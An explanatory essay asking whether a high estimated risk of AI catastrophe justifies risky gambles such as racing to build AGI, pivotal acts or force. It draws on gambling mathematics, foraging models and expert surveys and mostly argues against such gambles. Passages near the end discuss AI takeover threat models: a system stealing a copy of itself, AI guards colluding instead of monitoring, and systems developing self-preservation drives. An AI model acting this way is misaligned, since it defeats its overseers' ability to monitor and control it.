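# Whether a high baseline risk of AI catastrophe justifies high-variance gambles

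## The argument and its premises

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to end in disaster unless something changes. If the present course leads almost surely to catastrophe, a risky plan with a small chance of a good outcome can seem better than a cautious plan that leaves the course as it is. The risky plan is a high-variance gamble, meaning that its possible results range far more widely, for better and for worse, than those of the cautious plan. This reasoning appears in debates about whether a careful company should race to build powerful AI before its rivals do, and whether the fear of human extinction could excuse the use of force.

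A version of this argument is conventional wisdom among startup founders. They hold that a company on course to run out of money should take long shots because it has little left to lose, but that one on course for profit shouldn't risk a large part of its value on a single bet, even at favourable odds.

The usual example is FedEx, which began operations in April 1973 and ran through its capital within a year or two. Fox Business' *How Fred Smith rescued FedEx from bankruptcy by playing blackjack* puts the company's debts in the millions of dollars. Its founder, Fred Smith, asked the board of General Dynamics, a defence manufacturer, for money and was refused. FedEx then had about $5,000 in the bank and a jet fuel bill of $24,000. Smith flew to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack. Now I Know's *How FedEx Gambled Its Way to Success* retells the episode from a book by Roger Frock, then the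 head of operations. Frock found nearly $32,000 in the account on Monday morning and asked Smith how he could have taken the last $5,000. Smith shrugged and said, "Without the funds for the fuel companies, we couldn't have flown anyway."

That answer contains most of the argument. The payoff had a threshold: FedEx needed $24,000 to pay its fuel bill, and $5,000 or $15,000 would have been equally useless. Losing the money would also have left FedEx roughly where it was going to be on Monday anyway. Under those two conditions, even a casino game, which loses money on average, can be a sensible use of cash. But people tell the story because Smith won, and his winnings kept FedEx running for only another week. The lasting help came from General Dynamics, which invested shortly afterwards.

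The terms for such cases come from the investor and essayist Paul Graham (2015). A startup is "default alive" if, with constant expenses and its recent rate of revenue growth, it will reach profitability on the money it has left. Otherwise it is "default dead". Graham tells founders to ask early which kind of company they have, while they can still repair the product and hold back on hiring. He does not advise default-dead companies to gamble. He observes that kill-or-cure strategies suit venture capitalists, who own shares in many companies and can withstand losing most of them, whereas a founder has one company and wants above all for it to survive. Humanity is in the founder's position, since it has no other civilisation to fall back on.

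In an online discussion among people worried about AI, one writer retold the FedEx story and asked whether humanity, in the absence of transformative AI, is default-alive or default-dead. One participant gave humanity a 90 percent chance of lasting many millennia without such AI; another thought that the species is default-alive even though its individual members are not. If humanity would do well without advanced AI, the FedEx comparison is a reason against staking civilisation on building it. The argument for desperate measures rests on the premises that advanced AI is coming by the present route and that humanity is default-dead on that route. Humanity could be default-alive without advanced AI and default-dead on the present route, and a person who believes both has reason to ask whether the route can change before asking which long shot to take.

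The comparison also depends on who bears the loss when a gamble fails. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) includes a formal example in which an agent chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a coin flip that wins or loses 10. The flip averages zero, so an agent that bears its own losses takes the sure payment. An agent close to ruin may take the flip, because it will not be around to settle the debt. If the loss counts for nothing, the flip is worth 5 on average. A founder gambling with creditors' money faces the same incentive. For AI, the question is whether a failed gamble would leave the world worse off, even if it makes no difference to someone who has already given up on the world.

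### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds them. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or humanity want, and misaligned if it does not. The worry about alignment starts from the fact that engineers build these systems by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation.

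Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of AI, argue that a superintelligence built by anything like current methods would develop strange goals of its own and kill everyone. Kraus (2025) reviews their book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He agrees that the danger deserves attention but finds the case unproven, because he thinks nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or how society will respond before such a system exists.

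An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had, such as a world in which people survive but never again control their own affairs. A person's p(doom) is an informal name for their probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparably bad, permanent outcome. People often mean different things by these numbers. They may be estimating the risk over the next decade or the next hundred years, and they may assume that superintelligence gets built or include the chance that it never does.

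The baseline risk is more useful for decisions than p(doom). It is the probability of catastrophe if a particular actor does not take the gamble and events run their expected course. An overall forecast like p(doom) already includes some chance that somebody takes the gamble and that it goes badly, so a person could report a high p(doom) because they expect reckless rescue attempts.

### Six premises

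Spelled out, the argument for taking a high-variance gamble runs as follows.

1. Catastrophe is very likely by default.
2. The default is about as bad as any outcome could be.
3. The gamble offers a better chance of a good outcome than the default does, and a better chance than every other available option.
4. The actor can judge this reliably.
5. The gamble does not make other actors behave more dangerously.
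6. No moral or legal constraint rules the gamble out.

If all six hold, the actor should take the gamble. A high p(doom) bears directly on only the first.

Some people fully accept that premise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, treats loss of control to AI, probably followed by human extinction, as the default outcome of superintelligence in the near term. Expert opinion as a whole is much more divided. The more than 100 experts who guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) disagree about how severe the risks may become and whether present safeguards will be adequate. The argument also depends on how likely "very likely" is. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent may be right to find it intolerable, but their situation is like that of a company with an 80 percent chance of reaching profitability, not like Smith's.

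Premise 2 is that the world is already heading for the worst possible outcome. If so, a failed gamble cannot make things worse. For FedEx, bankruptcy was more or less the worst possible outcome. But a 95 percent baseline risk of AI catastrophe leaves a 5 percent chance that things go well, and a failed gamble can eliminate that chance. It can also cause harms that would not have happened otherwise. The MIRI researchers themselves list catastrophic misuse of AI and war between great powers alongside loss of control as outcomes to avoid, and a plan that lowers one of these risks may raise another.

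Premise 3 requires comparing a bold plan with both the default and the other available plans, but people tend to make only the first comparison, which is easier. Suppose the default has a 5 percent chance of a good outcome and a bold plan has a 10 percent chance. The bold plan doubles humanity's chances, but it is still the wrong choice if a slower plan has a 15 percent chance.

A high baseline risk also doesn't show that the bold plan offers even its 10 percent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) illustrates this in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time, and on tails everyone goes to hell. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to fix the coin in return for your wallet. The 50 percent chance of hell gives you no reason to believe the stranger. A Pascal's mugging is a demand like this one, for a real sacrifice in exchange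 for a minute chance at a vast benefit. Thornley still thinks that a person's chance of helping to avert catastrophe through work on AI safety is high enough to take seriously. His point is that this chance, rather than the baseline risk, is the probability to consider. For a gamble that can backfire, the calculation should also include the chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened.

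Smith could easily satisfy premise 4, because he knew the size of the fuel bill and the odds at blackjack can be calculated. Nobody can calculate the odds in the same way for a plan to save the world from superintelligence. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, borrows a rule from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is far behind should stop trying to limit the damage and plan around the few cards, the "outs", that could still win. Ladish likes the attitude but warns that the real world is much more complicated than a card game. A player knows what is in the deck, while someone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may have to spend most of their time finding out whether any outs exist before they can play to one.

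The argument needs premise 5 because competitors, unlike Smith's blackjack table, respond to a gambler's desperation by becoming more dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, reports that Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen even without him. One company may be right to reason this way, but when several do, each one's decision to join becomes part of the default that the others cite as a reason for joining. A complete estimate under premise 3 would already include these reactions, but they deserve a separate premise because people focused on their own plans can easily assume that everyone else's behaviour will stay the same.

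Premise 6 is a moral claim, whereas the first five concern what would happen. Someone could accept those five and still deny that a private person may impose a deadly risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Others think that stakes this large override ordinary constraints, and even an accurate estimate of the risk would not settle the disagreement.

A gamble can make sense even if the premises do not all hold perfectly. If failure would be somewhat worse than the default, a large enough gain in the chance of success can make up for it. But the estimate in premise 3 must then show a clear margin, and the actor must be able to trust that estimate, as premise 4 requires.

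### Where people apply the argument

One application is the pivotal act, a single action, usually imagined as using powerful AI, after which others could no longer cause an AI catastrophe. In a common version, a team that has built an aligned AGI uses it to shut down every other AGI project by force, though not necessarily violently.

The race-to-win argument is less exotic, since companies and governments can act on it now. The argument is that someone will build dangerous AI anyway, so a more careful actor should build it first. It can appeal even to actors who don't want a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that would both rather pause together than race together, but each fears that if it pauses alone, its rival will keep going and win, despite the risk.

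The last category is unlawful or violent action, from sabotage by individuals to the use of force by states against AI projects abroad. If the argument held here, a forecast of extinction would justify acts that almost everyone would otherwise condemn.

People who put the risk very high disagree sharply about whether it justifies high-variance gambles. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that declared survival unattainable and proposed that humanity aim for "death with dignity". In the discussion, one reader asked about desperate strategies that people had earlier discarded as too risky, reasoning that a cornered rat should always fight. Another asked whether those strategies, if they failed, would do serious damage and destroy the possible futures that still had hope. Yudkowsky's post argued against wild schemes. Ladish disliked its gloomy framing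 but agreed with it on this, writing that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares now propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. The researcher Andrew Critch, who has put his p(doom) at 85 percent, is a prominent critic of planning for pivotal acts.

Some of the people running the race give much lower figures. Dario Amodei has spoken of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and his company, Anthropic, builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world. So readiness to gamble does not simply rise with the estimate of risk, and may even fall. In an online discussion of *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*, one participant objected to the title's claim because such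 forecasts can determine whether an action helps or harms. On this view, the case for racing depends on how the danger of AGI in a rival's hands compares with the danger of an accidental catastrophe. If an accident is the larger danger, and winning the race does little to prevent it, a higher estimate of that danger is a reason to stay out of the race.

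## When a wider spread of outcomes raises the chance of success

### The break-even rule

The simplest case has two outcomes, survival and catastrophe. Let s be the chance of survival if the actor leaves the default in place, and g the chance if the actor gambles. If survival has a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0, the default has an expected value of s and the gamble has an expected value of g. So the gamble is right if and only if g is greater than s, which equals one minus the baseline risk.

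Someone who puts the baseline risk at 90 percent should therefore prefer a gamble with an 11 percent chance of success to the default. If they put it at 20 percent, they should refuse any gamble with less than an 80 percent chance, and few desperate plans could offer that. The argument for desperate measures is sound up to this point. But a high baseline only reduces the chance of success a plan needs and, as in Thornley's story of the coin, does not show that any plan has that chance.

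The value of g must also allow for a gamble that backfires. Let r be the chance that the plan rescues a world otherwise headed for catastrophe, and b the chance that it ruins a world otherwise headed for survival. Then

g = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)r

and g exceeds s exactly when (1 − s)r is greater than sb. At a 90 percent baseline the doomed cases outnumber the safe ones nine to one, so the plan can be worth trying even if b is several times as large as r. At a 20 percent baseline, r has to be more than four times b.

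A plan might have a 30 percent chance of ruining a safe world and a 5 percent chance of rescuing a doomed one. If the baseline risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, the plan cuts the chance of survival from 80 percent to 57 percent. If the baseline risk is 90 percent, the plan raises the chance of survival from 10 percent to 11.5 percent. But if the chance of rescue is 3 percent instead of 5, the plan lowers survival to 9.7 percent even at the 90 percent baseline. Whether the plan helps at that baseline can therefore depend on a difference of two percentage points in the chance of rescue, which nobody knows how to measure.

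Variance has no value in itself under this rule. When the outcomes are worth 1 and 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. A 10 percent chance of survival and a 90 percent chance therefore have the same variance, 0.09, though the second is clearly better. Starting from 10 percent, a plan that raises the chance to 50 percent increases the variance, and a plan that lowers the chance to 5 percent reduces it. So when the starting chance is low, higher variance can be a sign of a better chance, but the only reason to choose the plan is that it improves the chance of survival.

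"High-variance" is a useful description only if it refers to something that comes before the final outcome, such as points in a game, money in the bank, or progress on making AI safe. If that quantity must reach a certain level, a wider spread can raise or lower the chance of reaching it.

### Falling short of a threshold

Biologists have a standard model of this situation, in which a small bird forages on a winter's day. It cannot feed at night, so it needs a certain reserve of energy at dusk to live until morning. Any reserve above that requirement is as good as any other, and any reserve below it means death, which makes this a threshold payoff. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, assume that the reserve at dusk follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The standard deviation measures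 how widely the results spread. If T is the threshold, then

P(success) = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The fraction inside the brackets is the distance from the average to the threshold, measured in units of spread, and the chance of success rises as the fraction falls. When the average is below the threshold, the fraction is positive and a larger σ shrinks it towards zero, which helps. When the average is above the threshold, the fraction is negative and a larger σ again pulls it towards zero, which now hurts.

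The table applies the formula to an actor whose average result is one unit below the threshold and to another whose average is one unit above it.

| Strategy | Average one unit below | Average one unit above |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: σ = 0.5 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Wider spread: σ = 2, same average | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Wider spread at a cost: σ = 2, average one unit lower | 15.9% | 50% |

In the last row, the gamble lowers the average result but raises the chance of success about sevenfold for the actor below the threshold. The average could fall by as much as three units before that actor's chance dropped back to 2.3 percent. For the actor above the threshold, the same gamble turns near-certain success into about an even chance, so uncertainty about which side of the threshold one is on is a reason against gambling.

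In the model, a worse outlook does not always strengthen the case for gambling. If the average is five units below the threshold, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 lifts the chance of success from practically nothing to 0.6 percent. At ten units below, the same increase lifts it only to about one in 3.5 million. In this example the gain is greatest when the average is a little under one unit below the threshold, and it shrinks as the shortfall gets larger or smaller. Lim and colleagues make this point about birds: far from the threshold, the choice of feeding strategy hardly affects survival, so natural selection on that choice is weak. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is almost certain because the problem is far beyond anyone's ability to solve should expect nearly all the gambles to fail too.

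Real animals follow the model only some of the time. De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues (2021), in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, summarise the founding experiment, which offered yellow-eyed juncos a choice between a steady feeder and a variable one with the same average. The birds preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it. Later reviewers found the experimental support for the rule weak. Lim and colleagues reply that the failures tend to involve larger species, for which one bad day is not fatal. Such an animal doesn't really face a threshold on any given night. Stephens and Charnov (1982), in *Optimal foraging*, present an early model with a worked example in which getting the most energy and avoiding starvation may call for similar behaviour. If that is common, an animal will seldom need to accept a much lower average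 intake to get a wider spread.

In sport, we can calculate more exactly how much of the average score is worth giving up for a wider spread of outcomes. In *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, Skinner (2011) imagines a basketball team that makes 50 percent of its two-point shots and 30 percent of its three-point shots, playing an opponent that shoots only twos and makes 55 percent of them. Switching to threes lowers the team's expected score by 10 percent and increases the variance by about 90 percent. Skinner finds that the team should switch once it trails by more than about 0.39 points for each possession left, or about 8 points with 20 possessions to go.

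This team is the underdog even when the score is tied. With 20 possessions left in such a game, Skinner's formula gives it about a 38 percent chance of winning if it keeps shooting twos and about 30 percent if it switches to threes. In the terms of the AI debate, the team faces a baseline risk of 62 percent and would still be wrong to gamble. Expecting to lose justifies a gamble that lowers the average only if the shortfall is large compared with that reduction.

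### Bold play

*How to Gamble If You Must* (Chen, Grigorescu and Shepp, 2009) describes a problem from a book by the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. A gambler owes money to the mafia, who will kill her if she doesn't repay the whole debt, and her only source of money is a casino.

Suppose she has $10, needs $20, and can bet only on red at an American roulette table, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red. If she stakes the whole $10 at once, she succeeds 47.4 percent of the time. She could instead bet $1 at a time until she has either $20 or nothing. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after the same book, derives the chance that a gambler with x dollars who bets this way reaches a target of a dollars:

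((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1)

Here p is the chance of winning each bet and q is the chance of losing it. The formula follows because her chance of success at any point equals p times her chance with one dollar more, plus q times her chance with one dollar less. If she has $10 and a target of $20, her chance of success is 25.9 percent, so the careful method nearly halves her chance of staying alive.

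The reason is the house's advantage. She will finish with either $20 or nothing, so her chance of success is her average final sum divided by $20. Each dollar she stakes on red loses about 5.3 cents on average. A single $10 bet costs her 53 cents on average, leaving $9.47, which is 47.4 percent of $20. The $1 bets last about 92 spins on average and cost her an average of $4.83, leaving $5.17. Betting everything at once is better because she stakes less money in total on a game that favors the house.

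If she had a 52 percent chance of winning each bet, the $1 bets would become the better choice. They would succeed 69 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the single bet, because each dollar staked would earn her 4 cents on average and she would stake far more dollars in total.

Bold play is therefore right when each further step works against you and wrong when patience helps. A high estimate of AI risk doesn't settle which situation humanity is in. Two people could both put the baseline risk at 80 percent, one because AI systems are becoming powerful faster than anyone is learning to control them, and the other because safety research started late but is catching up. The first person has some reason to act boldly and soon, while the second has reason to seek more time for that research.

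Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy gives a gambler in an unfair game a better chance of reaching a target than bold play. At every turn, she stakes either everything she has or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less (Schweinsberg, 2004, *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*). Bold play still cannot overcome the house's advantage. In such a game, the chance of success under any strategy is at most the starting money divided by the target (LibreTexts, *Optimal Strategies*). Fred Smith had $5,000 and a $24,000 fuel bill, so his limit was about 21 percent. Bold play on red at roulette would have given him about an 18 percent chance. If he kept winning, he would have staked the $5,000, then the resulting $10,000, and then only the $4,000 still missing.

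Bold play is not the only optimal strategy, and Chen and colleagues call the solution "highly non-unique". For example, a gambler with $7 who needs $20 can stake all $7, or she can aim for $10 first by staking $3. If she loses the $3, she continues boldly towards $10 with her remaining $4. If she reaches $10, she stakes all of it. Both methods give her the same chance of reaching $20, so the theorem does not show that a desperate actor must always make the largest move available.

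Longer odds don't help much either. Chen and colleagues describe a casino in which the gambler can choose any odds she likes, as long as she loses the same amount on average for each dollar staked. At roulette's house advantage, her chance of turning $10 into $20 rises only from 47.4 percent to a limit of about 48.1 percent. She gets close to that limit by making a series of small bets at long odds, each of which would bring her to $20 if it won. After a loss she still has most of her money for another attempt.

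The rule can also fail when the gambler can't stake as much as she likes. Schweinsberg discusses casinos that limit the size of each bet. Suppose the limit is $6, the target is $20 and she has $9.90. If she bets the full $6 and loses, she has $3.90, and three wins in a row will bring her only to $19.80. If she bets $5.90 and loses, she has $4, and three wins in a row will bring her to exactly $20. The smaller stake is therefore better when each bet has a low enough chance of winning. Chen and colleagues mention another exception, in which money loses value over time and bold play is best at some fortunes but not others.

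A gambler who doesn't know the odds has a further reason to hold something back. Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1973), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found a strategy that is nearly optimal whether the game is fair, unfair or favourable. The gambler sets aside a small reserve and plays boldly with the rest, and if she loses that, she makes tiny bets from the reserve. If the game is unfair, holding back the reserve barely lowers her chance of reaching her target. If the game is favourable, the reserve eventually grows to the target. But this works only if she can make bets as small as she likes and has unlimited time. When she must bet whole dollars and has exactly half the target, her only optimal first bet is everything she has if the game is unfair and $1 if it is favourable, and no compromise is close to optimal in both cases.

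*Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* analyses a game in which two players bet against each other and one player's loss is the other's gain. It describes an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, in which the disadvantaged player bets boldly and the favoured player bets timidly. A plan that is reasonable for a competitor who is far behind can therefore be a mistake for the one in front.

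### What the models need

All these results assume a sharp threshold, so the gambler who ends with $19 dies just like the one who ends with nothing. If near misses were valuable in proportion to how close they came, only the average would matter, and a gamble that lowered it would be a loss. If each additional unit were worth less than the one before, a wider spread would be harmful even if the average stayed the same. Extinction comes close to a sharp threshold, since nobody benefits from having almost avoided it. But many efforts to reduce AI risk can be worthwhile even if they only partly succeed, such as a safety method that works on most systems or a law that slows some developers.

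They also need a deadline, such as nightfall for the bird or the due date of the gambler's debt. Skinner shows that as a game gets longer, the expected gap between two teams grows in proportion to the number of plays, but the spread grows only with the square root of that number. With four times as many plays, the gap is four times as large and the spread only twice as large. The result of a long enough game therefore depends almost entirely on the average, and a team does best to raise its average and ignore the variance.

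Time can also change the average. An actor one unit below the threshold who could gain two units by waiting would raise the chance of success from 2.3 percent to 97.7 percent without gambling, whereas gambling today would raise it to 30.9 percent. If the gamble will still be available later, even an actor who expects no such improvement may have little reason to take it before finding out whether the position has improved.

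The worst outcome must also be fixed. In the models, the gambler can't lose more than she has, so every failure counts the same. If a failed gamble can leave the world worse off than the default, as when a failing bank gambles for resurrection with its depositors' money, comparing g with s is no longer enough to decide whether to gamble.

Finally, there must be no better option. Skinner's example from American football shows how easily people can miss one. A team can run for 3 yards with a 90 percent chance of success, throw a short pass for 10 yards with a 25 percent chance, or throw a "Hail Mary", a very long pass that gains 50 yards with a 2 percent chance. On average these gain 2.7, 2.5 and 1 yards. With ten plays left, Skinner's approximation favours the run if the team needs fewer than 28 yards, the short pass if it needs between 28 and 49, and the Hail Mary if it needs more than 49.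 The second boundary is rough, because a single successful Hail Mary is usually enough. The short pass is therefore the best choice over a wide range of deficits, but a coach who sees that running can't win the game may overlook it and think the only alternative is the Hail Mary.

### Kelly betting

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, John Kelly (1956), a physicist at Bell Labs, studied a gambler who has an advantage over the house and can keep betting. He showed that she can use inside information about the results to make her money grow exponentially, and he worked out the fastest possible rate. For bets that pay even money, she achieves that rate by staking a fraction 2p − 1 of her current money each time, where p is her chance of winning. She stakes 4 percent if her chance is 52 percent, and 20 percent if it is 60 percent. Tijms (2024) explains that the essential feature is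 that she always keeps a fixed fraction of her capital in reserve. At roulette the formula gives a negative number, so a gambler who follows it doesn't play.

A gambler who repeatedly stakes everything will almost certainly go broke, even when the odds favor her. Suppose she starts with $10 and stakes all her money on each of ten even-money bets, with a 60 percent chance of winning each one. Her average result is about $62, and no other way of betting has a higher average. But that average comes entirely from a 0.6 percent chance of ending with $10,240, and the other 99.4 percent of the time she ends with nothing. Verkes points out in an account of Kelly's model that if she plays indefinitely, she will lose everything with probability one. A Kelly gambler, who keeps a reserve, turns $10 into about $75 over 100 such bets if she wins 60 and loses 40.

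Many gamblers stake less than Kelly's formula allows, because even the Kelly stake can lead to large losses along the way. In an example from *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, a gambler who bets the full Kelly stake has a 9.3 percent chance of losing at least half her money, and betting 40 percent of that stake reduces the chance to 0.58 percent. Smaller stakes also protect a gambler who has overestimated her advantage.

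Kelly betting and bold play are consistent because they apply to different situations. The odds favour the Kelly gambler, so going broke would cause her to lose all her valuable future bets. The gambler with a debt to the mafia has no such future unless she wins tonight.

Some writers have used Kelly's reasoning to argue against building advanced AI. They argue that civilisation can keep taking chances on new technologies because it can recover when some turn out badly. Building a technology that might kill everyone is like betting the whole bankroll, because civilisation could not recover from losing. The same reasoning counts against a desperate rescue plan that could itself cause extinction.

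People who think the baseline risk is high can reasonably reply that everything is already at stake, and that declining the gamble would not remove the danger. Kelly's rule offers little help in that situation. It amounts to maximising the average logarithm of one's money, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Applied literally to extinction, it makes every option with any chance of total ruin infinitely bad, whether the chance is 1 percent or 99 percent. To choose between two such options, one has to go back to comparing g with s.

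Kelly's reasoning does give that person a reason to look for a third option that puts less at stake. One participant in an online debate about Kelly betting and AI suggested treating AI research as many separate bets, and taking some to see how they turn out before deciding how much more to risk. That works only if the early failures are small enough to survive.

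## How far a high baseline estimate can be trusted

The break-even rule needs a figure for the baseline risk, but nobody can measure one because there is no record of past superintelligences to show how often they end in disaster. The available figures are opinions, which vary with who is answering, which outcome they have in mind and even the format in which they have to give the number.

### What surveys and forecasters report

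The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey asked about the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI remains no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

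This measure differs somewhat from existential catastrophe. It includes a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild, but excludes a bloodless, permanent loss of human control. The institute used a similar measure in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Hadshar gives the tournament's median estimates as 2.13 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among AI experts.

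The most widely quoted figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Each researcher was randomly assigned one of three versions of a question about the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent for the plain version and for one limited to the next hundred years, but 10 percent for one that named human inability to control AI as the cause. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

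The format of the answer can matter far more. In another 2023 study, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage. When the researchers first mentioned rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about one in 15 million. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI authors, replies that she knows of only one such result. She adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the risk give similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest, which would be strange if reflection made it look tiny.

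The answers behind the median also vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers to the plain version of the question ran from 0 to 70 percent, with an average of 16.2 percent. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 percent, with much closer agreement. But he thinks the models probably reflect what people have written, including the published surveys, so their answers are not 241 independent opinions.

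Groups of people who choose to think about the subject give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of a 25 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience's median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent.

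| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, slow or rapid progress | 2% or 10% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |
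| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 40–60% |

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and conceals their uncertainty. When they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3 percent named existential risk. That is compatible with the 2023 result, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

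Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complained that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. If worried people had been more likely to take part, the median would be too high. AI Impacts answers this well by pointing out that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also had a median of 5 percent.

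Estimates from well-known people span almost the whole range. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99 percent. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, said 20 percent in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a figure below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio.

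*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that part of this disagreement is about what counts as "doom". In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave two estimates that could each be called his p(doom): a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

Different definitions can't explain why LeCun and Yampolskiy are so far apart, though. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that its users can always switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Only 21 percent of the sample had heard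 of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Lack of familiarity may make people complacent, but people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

None of the broader expert samples supports the premise that catastrophe is very likely. A 10 percent risk would make AI one of the greatest dangers humanity faces and justify a lot of effort to reduce it. But at that baseline, a gamble would need a better than 90 percent chance of success to lower the risk, so anyone who wants to justify desperate measures has to explain why most experts are wrong.

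### The charge of overconfidence

Critics often object that the highest estimates depend on long chains of argument. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims, from the feasibility of powerful AI agents to the permanent disempowerment of humanity by misaligned ones. He gave each claim a probability of between 40 and 95 percent, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplied together, these probabilities came to about 5 percent, although he later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. An estimate of 95 percent by this method would require a probability of about 99 percent for each of the six claims.

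Soares thinks the method is biased. In his view, disaster is the default and survival requires many things to go right. If survival depended on six conditions and each had a 65 percent chance of being met, given the others, the chance of survival would be under 8 percent. Both calculations are valid, but they give opposite results because they start from different assumptions about which outcome needs special circumstances. We can't determine which assumption is right by multiplying probabilities.

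Grace has suggested a different source of error, in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". People who reason this way conclude that nothing can stop companies that have some incentive to build dangerous AI, that a regulation is worthless if it would miss one dangerous project, and that a pause is useless if it can't last forever. She called her suggestion a weak guess and possibly an unfair one, but many arguments do fail to consider how strong each force is. A five-year pause is worth more than a five-week one, and a forecast should reflect the difference.

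Kraus makes a similar point about takeover itself. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for a system to steal a copy of itself, and better security at biological laboratories would make it harder to start a pandemic. Cheap, fast models could check a more capable system's messages and memory for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could find routes nobody had anticipated, and that AI systems set to guard one another might collude instead. They may be right about a system far beyond human ability, but their reply is less convincing for one that is only moderately superhuman, because each obstacle could matter to it.

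A more basic problem is that nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent; AI reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to discount low risk estimates that depend on slow progress. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy showed no clear relationship to how much existential risk they expected.

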